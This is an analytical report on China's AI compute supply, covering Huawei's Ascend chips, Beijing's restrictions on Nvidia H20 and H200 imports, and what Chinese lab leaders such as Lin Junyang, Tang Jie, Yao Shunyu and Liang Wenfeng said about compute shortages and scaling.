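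Patel and colleagues found that most of Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs contained dies made in Taiwan by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei. Huawei got about 2.9 million of these dies through another Chinese company, Sophgo. If all of them ended up in working chips, they would provide as much compute as about 1.1 million H100s. This is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 for all the Chinese-made compute available in 2026, so a large part of what analysts count as domestic may rely on dies made in Taiwan.

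China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can make 7-nanometre chips, several generations behind TSMC. CSIS expected in early 2025 that, without EUV machines, SMIC would stay at that level or at a flawed 5 nanometres for many years. MERICS reports that Huawei had access to up to 70% of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity, which left little for rivals such as Cambricon and MetaX. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Huawei was preparing three plants of its own and that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre output in 2026. Geopolitechs cautioned that these plans depended on getting foreign equipment and producing fewer defective chips, neither of which was certain.

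Memory may be the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the United States restricted their export. That is enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. CXMT, China's main maker of such memory, was then still a year from producing it in useful quantities.

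Huawei says the Ascend 950 uses high-bandwidth memory of its own design. *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use. This suggests that at least some of the memory is available, but it doesn't show how much China can make. Among other companies, JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads have announced a cluster of 100,000 chips, and Sugon exhibited what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) called the first Chinese-made cluster of that size.

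### Beijing turns down Nvidia's chips

Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip that might let someone track it or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In August Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had also caused offence by saying that Washington wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

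The restrictions then widened. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told big technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had cut down for China. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. Nvidia had hoped to sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. It sold about $50 million worth, or about 4,000 chips if each sold for $12,000.

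Beijing was less consistent about the H200. In early January 2026, Reuters reported that customs officers had orders not to let the chip in and that officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary. By the end of the month, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had conditional permission for more than 400,000. Yet by November, several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 were still held up in Hong Kong. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October would equal about 90,000 H200s at $27,000 each, the price Reuters had reported for Chinese customers.

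Nvidia's chips and Huawei's compare as follows, on the manufacturers' ratings:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |

By refusing the H20, China gave up some good inference chips but little training power. Refusing the H200 means giving up far more, because it is faster than both Huawei chips at arithmetic, has more memory bandwidth, and comes with mature software. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have as much rated computing power as about 2,000 CloudMatrix systems, twice as many as Huawei had deployed. ChinaTalk estimates that they would increase the compute inside China by about a third.

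### The Chinese arguments for and against

Beijing is accepting less compute now in return for demand that should help Chinese chips improve. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for an AI industry that is "independent and controllable" in both hardware and software. The Chinese technology outlet Zimubang, in a translation by Geopolitechs, wrote that if buyers get used to Chinese suppliers and developers write for Chinese platforms, the country will depend less on foreign technology for good, even if Washington later relaxes its rules. Washington's reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip give Beijing reason to be cautious about relying on US suppliers.

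This argument is probably strongest for software. Most AI code is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and few developers will spend months moving to Huawei's alternative, CANN, while they can still buy Nvidia chips. Xu said that DeepSeek's success had brought Huawei many complaints and suggestions from Ascend customers, and that the company responded by opening much of CANN to outside developers. More users would find more faults, and fixing them might bring Huawei's chips closer to their rated speed without any change to the hardware.

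Huawei also says the sacrifice is small. Tao Jingwen, a Huawei director, said in August 2025 that companies led by Huawei should already be able to "largely overcome" the American restrictions, a stronger claim than Ren had made two months earlier. Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026) quotes Xu conceding that single Ascend chips and their software still trail Nvidia's, though he was confident that supernodes made up for the gap.

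In February 2025, Li Guojie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering favoured saving compute through better algorithms, but called computing power "definitely a necessary condition" for solving AI's problems, in CSIS's translation. He also expected demand for inference to exceed demand for training. He wasn't discussing Nvidia purchases, but his view implies that a model company loses both experiments and customers while it waits for Chinese chips to improve. Chinese technology companies seemed to share this concern. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted Nvidia's chips despite the official pressure.

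The effect of Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases depends largely on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or of manufacturing capacity. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping out H200s won't produce more Ascends, because SMIC's output and the supply of memory limit production. China would lose the H200s' compute and gain only software experience and perhaps more investment in new plants. If Chinese chips are going unsold because buyers prefer Nvidia, the policy does increase demand for them. Huawei planned to launch its Ascend 950 cloud service abroad on 30 November 2026, two months after launching it in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). This suggests that Huawei expected to have some spare capacity, though it may also have wanted to enter foreign markets early to win customers.

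Beijing's decision to allow 400,000 H200s suggests that it saw a downside to refusing them all. As a compromise, it could let the leading labs train on Nvidia's chips and push inference, which needs more chips but tolerates faults better, onto Chinese ones. DeepSeek reportedly ended up splitting its work this way in 2025, after its attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips failed.

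## What lab leaders said at the AGI-Next meeting, January 2026

On 10 January 2026, while the Chinese government was still deciding how many Nvidia H200s to let in, several people who train China's leading models spoke publicly about how little compute they had. They were at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference co-hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, gave talks, but DeepSeek sent no one. Tang and Lin then joined a panel with Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Yao Shunyu, who had recently left OpenAI to run Tencent's AI research and took part by video. Li Guangmi moderated, and Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua professor, gave the closing speech.

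A Chinese technology account, Cyber Zen Heart, posted a 40-page transcript. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of it, including parts of the talks. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* covers only the panel. Geopolitechs calls its version a full transcript, but it often condenses what people said. The two translations sometimes differ in important ways.

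The speakers' pessimism was a little surprising. Zhipu and its rival MiniMax had together raised more than $1 billion on the stock market that week, according to Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*.

### Customers use up the chips

Li asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and called even that very optimistic, mainly because he thought the United States might have "one to two orders of magnitude" more compute than China, or 10 to 100 times as much. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while his team needed most of its own just to deliver what customers required.

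News reports changed the meaning of the 20%. Bloomberg reported a "less than 20%" chance that a Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI and Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs. World Journal's *中國AI四大巨頭 談中美AI競賽「中領先的機率不超過20%」* described it as the chance of leading the next paradigm, a basic change in how labs build AI. These are different forecasts, because a company could lead the industry without inventing the next paradigm. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed the figure to several speakers, but only Lin gave a number, and Yao thought the probability "quite high".

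The lower end of Lin's range for the compute gap is plausible, since Epoch AI's estimates of the two countries' shares of AI compute imply a gap of about sevenfold. A hundredfold gap looks too large for whole countries, though it could be right for the compute that particular labs have left for research.

Customer demand can widen the gap. Suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and uses half to serve users, while a Chinese lab has 10 units and uses 80%. The American lab then has 50 units left for other work and the Chinese lab has 2, so a tenfold gap becomes 25-fold. These shares are illustrative, since Lin didn't give exact ones.

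| | American lab | Chinese lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Left for research and training | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| Left if both halve the cost of serving users | 75 | 6 | 12.5 |

The Chinese lab has a tenth of the American lab's total compute but a twenty-fifth of its research compute. The last row shows why such a lab would work hard to make inference more efficient. Halving the compute needed for each answer triples what the Chinese lab has for research, while the American lab's research compute grows by half. An efficiency gain that both labs share can therefore narrow the relative gap in research compute, provided that users don't respond to lower prices by asking for more. Users tend to do so when a service is cheap and useful, and much of the benefit then disappears.

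The shortage Lin described partly results from Alibaba's priorities. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and he said much of Qwen's work was closely tied to the company's cloud customers. Those customers help pay for the chips, and Alibaba might put them ahead of speculative research even if it could buy every chip it wanted.

Lin said in his talk that his team lacked the compute to run every pre-training experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion. Training the smaller model on the same amount of text takes about a quarter of the compute. A junior colleague then persuaded him to release it, because many graduate students also lacked the resources to experiment on the larger one. Every lab tests ideas on small models first, but a well-funded lab would already consider a 7-billion-parameter model small.

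### The case for poor labs

Lin also saw an advantage in having few chips. He asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor, and said rich labs waste GPUs on training many things that turn out to be useless. He said a poor lab has to design its algorithms together with the software and machines they run on. "If you're very rich, there's little incentive to do that," he said in ChinaTalk's translation.

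Lin wanted to extend this to the chips themselves. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether models would still be transformers three years later, and whether they would still handle images as well as text, because a new chip takes about three years to develop. He replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. Five years later he was still there, models were still transformers, and he said he deeply regretted not pushing the chip team harder. He thought a Chinese company might now get another chance to design the next model and chip together.

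The story is as much about failed communication as about scarcity, since Lin says neither side understood what the other was doing. It also shows the risk of building a chip around one kind of model. The chip becomes a poor investment if the next paradigm needs something else, so the company has to predict three years ahead what models will need. Lin would have been right to choose transformers in 2021, but he admits he didn't know that at the time.

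### Tang Jie's "intelligence efficiency"

Tang warned the audience not to conclude from China's open models that China had overtaken the United States. He said the gap "might still be widening", because most American models are closed. Geopolitechs reports him as saying only that the gap may not have narrowed, and his reason supports this weaker claim better. If American companies hold back their best models, the gap is bigger than it appears in public tests. But it is widening only if the hidden part of the lead is growing, which nobody outside those companies can measure.

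On the panel he argued that labs should pay attention to what he called intelligence efficiency:

intelligence efficiency = gain in intelligence / additional investment

He said a lab that had increased its training data from 10 terabytes to 30 could go on to 100, but might spend one or two billion for very little benefit. He thought reinforcement learning was also giving smaller returns than when labs took it up in 2024. He attributed part of the waste to having to retrain the base model and then repeat the reinforcement learning for every advance. This was one reason he was interested in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its initial training.

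The scaling law that Hoffmann's team fitted illustrates his point. It predicts that using ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the error by about 0.072, and that another tenfold increase lowers it by about 0.051. The first increase adds nine times Chinchilla's compute and the second adds 90 times, so each unit of compute added in the second increase lowers the error by about a fourteenth as much.

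Tang's measure therefore falls for any lab that keeps scaling the same method. This makes it useful for deciding whether to spend the next billion on a bigger run or on looking for a better method, but much less useful for comparing labs. A lab that is behind can make its next gain with less investment, so it will look more efficient than the leader even if both use the same methods. Density and algorithmic efficiency avoid this problem because they compare what different models need to reach the same performance. Tang also didn't say how to measure intelligence.

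He called scaling the "dumbest" way to raise intelligence, but in his talk he listed continued scaling first among his plans for 2026. He seems to have meant that scaling works but takes no ingenuity. In ChinaTalk's version, he says in the same sentence that scaling brings gains and raises the upper limit of intelligence. Geopolitechs' version sounds more hostile to scaling because this concession appears in an earlier passage.

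Tang also distinguished between "scaling the known", adding more data to find the limit, and "scaling the unknown", putting resources into paradigms nobody has found yet. He wanted to do both, and for the second he listed new architectures for very long texts, better compression of knowledge, and memory. Compression may have limited room to improve, at least for obscure facts, since models of a given size have hardly got better at recalling them.

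Tang's two aims compete for money and chips, and he didn't say how Zhipu would divide these resources between them. A lab that put intelligence efficiency first would cut its largest runs to free up resources for experiments, but Tang did not propose that.

Yang Qiang is known for federated learning, in which organisations train a model together without sharing raw data. He wanted academics to work out how far intelligence can go on a fixed amount of computation and energy, and how to balance training against inference, because companies were too busy to study such questions. An answer to the first question would show the limit of what efficiency can achieve, which neither Tang's measure nor the densing law does.

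### When a cheaper model is good enough

Yao gave a commercial reason why efficiency can't always replace scale. In his example, an engineer who earns $200,000 a year has ten tasks a day. A very good model handles eight or nine, and a weaker one five or six. The engineer doesn't know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so somebody has to check all of them. That is why many Americans will pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $50 or $20. Yao expected the difference between strong and weaker models to matter more and more in business.

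He saw no sign of a slowdown in this market. He said progress there required only larger pre-trained models and careful post-training on real tasks, with little radical innovation. This is a fairly direct endorsement of scaling for at least the next few years.

Yao thought consumers were different. Most people, especially in China, use a chatbot as a better search engine and wouldn't notice if it improved at abstract mathematics. If they ask what to eat today, a good answer depends more on knowing the weather, where they are and what their spouse likes than on the size of the model. A company with few chips but a lot of data about its users can therefore do well in that market. Tencent, Yao's new employer, is such a company, so his view also favored its position.

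Yang Qiang was also more optimistic about consumer products. He compared AI with the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese companies built world-class applications such as WeChat. Both he and Yao thought that Chinese businesses' reluctance to pay for software held back the business market. If so, Chinese labs earn less from the customers who most need frontier models, which makes those models harder to fund regardless of chip supply.

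Yang Zhilin spoke mostly about Moonshot's optimiser and its work on long texts, but he also agreed with Yao that cheap output is no substitute for good output. He said intelligence isn't like electricity, because tokens from different models are not interchangeable. Zhang Bo, however, said in his closing speech that entrepreneurs should make AI as widely available as water or electricity.

Zhang was talking about responsibility, not the market or chips. He distinguished machines that can act, which already exist, from machines that can bear responsibility and machines that are conscious. He said governing the people who build and use AI matters more than governing the machines. But supplying AI like water takes an enormous amount of inference, and Lin had just complained that inference left him too little compute for research.

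### Copying well and betting rarely

Yao was optimistic about a Chinese lead because, he said, Chinese teams quickly reproduce a method once someone shows that it works, often with very few GPUs, and improve on parts of it. He said the same had happened in manufacturing and electric cars. The obstacles he named included chip production capacity, especially lithography, and the software that runs on the chips, but he considered a shortage of people willing to take big risks more important than either.

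Yao gave the example of pre-training, which is difficult, but because others have done it, a Chinese team can be confident of working it out within months. Nobody knows how to give a model long-term memory or continual learning, or whether it is possible with current methods, so fewer people try. Yao also complained that Chinese labs care too much about rankings on standard tests, and praised DeepSeek for caring less. He thought this might be partly because OpenAI began this work in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023.

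When Li asked which company in the world was most likely to lead a new paradigm in 2027, Yao named OpenAI. This is consistent with his high estimate for a Chinese lead, because a Chinese company could adopt a paradigm that OpenAI had discovered and improve on it, as Chinese carmakers did with electric cars. But it would have to catch up before the next discovery. If many business customers want only the best model, as Yao says, even a few months' delay after each discovery would lose it sales.

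### Does scarcity help labs find something new?

Lin's argument for poor labs is convincing for innovations that improve a design other labs have already shown to work, such as DeepSeek's scheduling method and Moonshot's technique for stabilising training. A lab short of chips has good reason to reduce waste, and it can see within days whether a software change has worked.

Looking for a new paradigm is different because most attempts fail. If each serious test of an unproven idea has a 2% chance of success, a lab with enough compute for ten tests has an 18% chance of at least one success. A lab with 25 times the research compute, as in the example above, can run 250 tests and has a 99% chance. It should expect about five successes and 245 failures. To the lab with less compute, those failures may look like the waste Lin described, but running many tests that fail is also how the other lab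 finds the few ideas that work.

The cautious research culture that Yao complained about may be partly an effect of scarcity. A team that can run only a few large experiments a year has reason to choose ones that will probably succeed, and its managers will want results that customers can use. More chips might make the same researchers bolder. But Yao and Lin both blamed culture as well. Lin said rich Americans had invested in early electric cars that leaked and sometimes killed people, and that rich Chinese would not have. Extra chips would do little to change investors' attitudes to risk.

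Some new ideas take little compute to try, as Muon did at first. But a lab that could test only at small scale would have missed the problems that Moonshot had to fix in Muon, and might have given up on the reinforcement learning behind R1, which failed on DeepSeek's smallest models.

Tang's remarks about universities also count against the idea that poverty breeds innovation. A few years earlier, he said, Chinese companies had about ten thousand GPUs where a university had one or none, so professors could hardly do research on large models. By early 2026 he thought the gap had narrowed to perhaps tenfold, and he expected new ideas from universities because they had more chips. Tang added that innovation tends to come when people have invested heavily in something and efficiency becomes the bottleneck. American labs have invested the most, so by this reasoning they should feel at least as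 much pressure to innovate as Chinese labs.

According to a more hopeful Chinese commentary on the meeting, republished by Longport, the whole world will have to compete on efficiency if returns from scaling fall, and China's experience of frugal innovation could then become an advantage. That could happen, particularly if careful engineering habits take years to learn. But American labs could adopt the same methods, as they could with R1's. The commentary concludes that China most lacks tolerance for uncertainty.

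Openness could also help China by letting labs share their test results. Under the same assumptions, five labs that can each run ten tests have a 64% chance of at least one success between them. This works only if they test different ideas, and Yao complained that Chinese teams crowd into the same safe problems.

Lin said the probability that innovation would emerge in China "isn't very large, but it is real". He didn't claim that scarcity was an advantage overall. Li, the moderator, ended the panel by asking for more compute and capital so that young researchers could have GPUs for three to five years.

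### Were the speakers lobbying?

Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that an unnamed China technology analyst thought the speakers were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy H200s. The timing is consistent with that view. In mid-January, within days of the meeting, customs officials reportedly received orders to block the chip, but by the end of the month Alibaba, Tencent and other companies had conditional permission to buy it.

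There is little other evidence. Bloomberg says the speakers named American export controls on chips and lithography equipment as constraints, but in the two English transcripts no speaker mentions Nvidia or asks for permission to import anything. Yao wanted China to solve its lithography problem, which is closer to Beijing's own policy. Tang asked for a better business environment in which people like Lin could spend less time on delivery. His company, Zhipu, is on an American trade blacklist, so it also had less to gain directly from the H200. Semafor notes that China was already reportedly close to approving imports.

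The speakers could have meant what they said even if they also hoped to influence officials. Alibaba and Tencent would benefit from more chips whether or not Beijing was listening, so it is reasonable to discount Lin's hundredfold figure a little. His argument depends most on his claim that customers use most of Alibaba's compute, which is harder to check.

### What the speakers have done since

Lin resigned from Alibaba on 3 March 2026, less than two months after telling the story about not knowing whether he would stay. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* says Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left the same day. Alibaba gave no official explanation at first. Company insiders cited in UDN's *阿里千問前負責人傳創業 估值20億美元開啟融資鎖定這個賽道* said Alibaba wanted to bring in more technical staff, which would have changed Lin's responsibilities, and he refused. Nothing in this account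 suggests he left over a shortage of chips.

On 26 March he published an essay arguing that the next stage of AI is "agentic thinking", in which a model reasons in order to act and revises its plan based on the results. In August he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai start-up that would build agents for the digital and physical worlds. Lianhe Zaobao's *原阿里AI技術核心人物林俊旸卸任五个月后创立新公司* lists Tencent among the company's investors and cites reports that the company raised $220 million at a $2 billion valuation. By November it had raised more money at a $5 billion valuation, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief's Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

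*A Shanghai Coup*, a City News Service opinion column, presents the company as part of a shift away from ever-larger foundation models, which probably overstates the change. Lin had already said in January that agents would need to interact with the physical world, and that they were achievable if labs kept raising the limits of their models, for example through scaling. He also said labs had not yet fully scaled reinforcement learning. A start-up with a few hundred million dollars would have trouble competing on model size, whatever its founder believed about scaling.

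Alibaba responded to his departure by putting its chief executive, Eddie Wu, in charge of a new foundation model task force and promising to invest more in AI, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*. In August the company claimed that its new Qwen3.8-Max had narrowly beaten Moonshot's Kimi K3 on important tests, according to Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). Zhipu released GLM-5 in February, a month after Tang said it would keep scaling.

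Yao now runs both Tencent's Hunyuan models and its AI infrastructure. *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'* (Deng, 2026) reports that in June Yao rejected worries that Tencent was moving too slowly. He compared the state of AI to personal computers in the 1970s and said the second half of the race was only beginning, with large markets still open in coding agents, models that handle images and sound, and embodied AI. He said setbacks were normal and companies should be honest about their shortcomings. This is consistent with his optimism in January, when he expected Chinese companies to do well by catching up, since a long race would give them more time to do so.

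## Liang Wenfeng on chips and scaling, 2023 to 2026

DeepSeek sent no one to the AGI-Next meeting, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, seldom speaks in public. Outsiders know his views on chips mainly from two interviews he gave to the Chinese business publication Waves, in 2023 and 2024, and from the leaked transcript of a long online meeting with investors in May 2026. The transcript has the most detail, but DeepSeek has never confirmed it.

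### Is the transcript genuine?

OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* dates the meeting to 20 May 2026, when DeepSeek was raising money from outside investors for the first time. The Low Down, a newsletter about Asia's digital economy, puts the round at 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), with 40% from Liang. The transcript began spreading on Chinese social media around 22 July.

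Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had not confirmed the document. The best evidence that it is genuine comes from *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) in the National Business Daily, which reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for it. DeepSeek did not answer the newspaper's questions.

Liang's reported reaction also suggests that the remarks are his. DeepSeek suspended a second funding round days after the leak, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors, according to Bloomberg articles quoted in Hacker News' *DeepSeek pause fundraise after comments on compute gap to US leaked*. 21世纪经济报道's *华为高层内部万字长文曝光* (2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, cited the minutes as Liang's view in a September talk to new employees. Guo may only have read them online, but Huawei works closely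 with DeepSeek and could easily have checked.

The remarks are therefore probably real, but the exact wording is unreliable. The text reads like speech-recognition output. At one point Liang discusses whether a model can reach the level of "Office" and "MIS", which are probably mistranscriptions of Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models. The Low Down interprets "MIS" as a piece of DeepSeek's own training software. Elsewhere he seems to say that DeepSeek will tackle "general intelligence" (通用智能) only after another problem, but when he described the same plan an hour or two earlier, the text had "embodied intelligence" (具身智能) instead.

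Translation adds further errors. An English version quoted on Hacker News has Liang mentioning 500 billion yuan, ten times the amount in the Chinese text. The Chinese text is more reliable, though any figure in it could have been misheard.

### 2023: wanting more compute before the controls

Liang was buying chips on a large scale before the United States restricted them. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) describes how his hedge fund spent about 200 million yuan on a computer with 1,100 GPUs, then 1 billion yuan in 2021 on another with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Only about five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs at the time of the interview, and the others included giants such as Baidu.

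Liang said that GPT-3 had made the direction clear in 2020 by showing that AI would need a lot of compute. He said researchers always want more compute, because after a small experiment they want to run a larger one. Research also needs more compute than copying a published model, he said, because it takes many experiments and comparisons, while copying takes only a few attempts.

Liang started with language models partly because he suspected that human thinking is essentially a process of weaving language in one's head. If so, human-like AGI could grow out of a language model. He said that language models already had some traits of AGI and were probably a necessary step towards it.

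The interview took place seven months after the first export rule, but Liang did not mention the rule or present scarcity as an advantage. He told 于 that innovation is expensive, inefficient and sometimes wasteful, and that it happens only once an economy is developed enough to afford it. He said cost and efficiency are critical when you are poor. Lin Junyang later argued nearly the opposite, that poor labs have more reason to innovate.

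### 2024: chips, not money

By July 2024 Liang was naming the export controls as a problem. In the second interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon. Money had never been its problem, he said, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies in general had enough money to innovate, since firms such as ByteDance and Tencent made large profits by world standards. He thought they lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people.

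He gave a rough estimate of how much extra compute Chinese labs needed. Compared with the best foreign labs, he thought the best Chinese ones might need twice the compute because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data:

2 × 2 = 4

On this estimate, a Chinese lab with a tenth of an American lab's chips would get results like those the American lab could get with a fortieth of them. Liang offered no measurements, so the fourfold figure is only an informed guess. But it counts against the view that scarcity quickly made Chinese labs more efficient than American ones. Liang founded the most efficient Chinese lab, and after 21 months of export controls he thought China was still getting less from each chip than the US.

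DeepSeek was trying to close this gap. Liang said that because the company's goal was AGI, it had to find designs that produced stronger models with limited resources, and he called this part of the research needed to scale up to larger models. He complained that Chinese companies treated the scaling law like Moore's Law, as something that would simply arrive while they waited. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI's failure to release GPT-5 cast doubt on scaling, he said he was fairly optimistic. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years.

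### 2026: no wall in sight

Liang was more explicit with the investors in 2026, saying that DeepSeek believed in scaling because larger models work better and can do more, and that only a lack of compute stopped it from scaling further. DeepSeek had trained the largest model its resources allowed, without concluding that this size was sufficient. In the version that 李 and 温 published, he said that people in Silicon Valley who declare scaling finished are talking about Silicon Valley, and that China is still far from the wall.

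Liang is well placed to say that scaling has not reached a ceiling in China. A lab that still gets clear gains from each larger model has good reason to want the next one. He told investors that he saw no ceiling at the American frontier either, but he has less basis for that view, since DeepSeek has never trained a model as large as the American ones and can only observe what others release.

Liang believed in scaling but did not think it was enough. When an investor suggested that language models could reach AGI through scaling alone, he replied only that he had not seen a limit. He described the route to AGI as a staircase, with chains of reasoning as the step for 2025 and agents, which carry out tasks over many actions, as the step for 2026. He said the next step was continual learning, and that a model without it would not deserve to be called the next generation.

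Liang gave the example of a new employee who spends two months getting to know a company. After that, the boss can say "ask Xiao Wang to come over" and the employee knows who Xiao Wang is, where to find him and what to watch out for. A current model can do the errand only if someone supplies all this each time, and nobody can supply everything a person has learned in two months. Once models can learn this way, Liang expects them to help build their own successors, slowly at first and then faster. He puts robots last, because by then AI could do most of the hard work of developing them.

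This view is nearly the opposite of Zhu Songchun's. Zhu thinks an AI must act in a world before it can be generally intelligent, but Liang would put off work on the physical world until AI can design its own successors. He also said DeepSeek would not work on video generation or world models, which predict how an environment changes, because neither currently raises the upper limit of intelligence.

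### The numbers he gave

Liang told investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 "H" chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He presumably meant Nvidia's Hopper generation, though he did not say which model. He said that more chips were on the way, nearly all from Nvidia, and that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 of its Ascend 950s.

He compared this with what he believed the largest American model required. He put that model at about 800 billion active parameters, when the largest Chinese models had a few tens of billions. To train one of the same size, he said, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, before counting any research. The last column below converts these figures at the chips' rated 8-bit speeds, on the assumption that a GB300 is about as fast as the GB200:

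| | Liang's figure | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chips | 20,000 H-class equivalents | 20,000 |
| Allocation from Huawei | 16,000 Ascend 950s | 8,000 |
| Needed to train a model of the largest American size, with Nvidia chips | 50,000 GB300s | 125,000 |
| The same, with Huawei chips | 200,000 Ascend 950s | 100,000 |

Liang said that four Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip, but OKdiario points out that he never said for which task. Based on rated speeds, it takes about five Huawei chips, so his ratio is reasonable for training, though it slightly overstates Huawei's performance.

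American labs do not publish the sizes of their models, so the 800 billion is Liang's own estimate or something he heard. If it is right, the number of chips makes sense. Training such a model on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, would take

6 × 800 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and 50,000 GB300s running at 30% of their 16-bit peak would finish in about seven weeks. DeepSeek's 20,000 H100-equivalents, at 400 trillion operations per second each, would need between seven and eight months. The same chips could repeat V4-Pro's training run in two weeks.

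That difference helps explain why Liang said both that DeepSeek could not train a model of the largest size and that it could complete such a run if it insisted. The run would leave no compute for the research that should come first, and DeepSeek would be unable to serve the finished model to users. It therefore planned to keep experimenting with models of a few tens of billions of active parameters, and hoped to start training one with perhaps 150 billion at the end of 2026 if things went well.

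Liang's figure of 20,000 is also relevant to an older dispute over how many chips DeepSeek had. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips. If most of Liang's 20,000 arrived in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek had far fewer the year before than SemiAnalysis estimated. The gap is smaller if many of the 50,000 were H20s, which are slow at arithmetic, or if High-Flyer kept a large share for itself. Liang also had a reason to make his stock sound small, since he was explaining to investors why he needed their money.

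### What money could and could not buy

In 2024 Liang said that the problem was chips, not money. In 2026 he still said that DeepSeek could not find enough chips, but price also mattered. He would buy as many as he could at a reasonable price and was willing to pay some premium. Ideally, he would spend the whole 50 billion yuan within six months, but he doubted that this was possible. He said the purchasing department would have done extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026.

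But Liang said China is short of compute both because its companies cannot buy the best chips at home and because they invest much less capital than American ones. He said even the full 50 billion yuan would not be enough to train a model as large as the largest American ones. Divided among 50,000 GB300s, that sum is 1 million yuan (about $140,000) per chip, five times what Reuters reported Chinese customers would pay for an H200. So he was probably including the cost of research and of running the model, or assuming very high prices on an unofficial market.

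ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* highlights a remark by Liang that big internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can buy some "noncompliant chips". It is unclear from the transcript whose rules he meant, or how many of these chips DeepSeek could buy. If the remark is accurate, DeepSeek was short of compute even though it could buy chips outside official channels.

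Liang said that DeepSeek was buying the 16,000 Ascends mainly to help Huawei improve its software and tools. The chips could train a current-generation model but not a next-generation one. He thought it would be clear within a year that Chinese chips had no serious software problem, partly because AI could now write much of the missing code. He added that it would have been hard for Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's in a normal market, but customers who could not buy Nvidia's had to make the alternative work.

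The remaining constraint was manufacturing capacity, which Liang expected to stay short for about three years. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's compute output in 2026 supports his view. A run of the size Liang described may still become possible on Huawei's hardware, since Huawei (2026) said in September that it was deploying and testing a training cluster of 256,000 chips.

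Liang told investors that every difference between China and the United States came from compute, including differences in talent. Researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and so learn less. This is plausible for talent, but his answers to later questions contradict the general claim. He said that DeepSeek lagged in post-training mainly because it lacked high-quality labelled data. About half of its core researchers were labelling data, and he expected the problem to take about another year to fix. He said neither money nor chips was the bottleneck.

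### Why low cost leads to larger models

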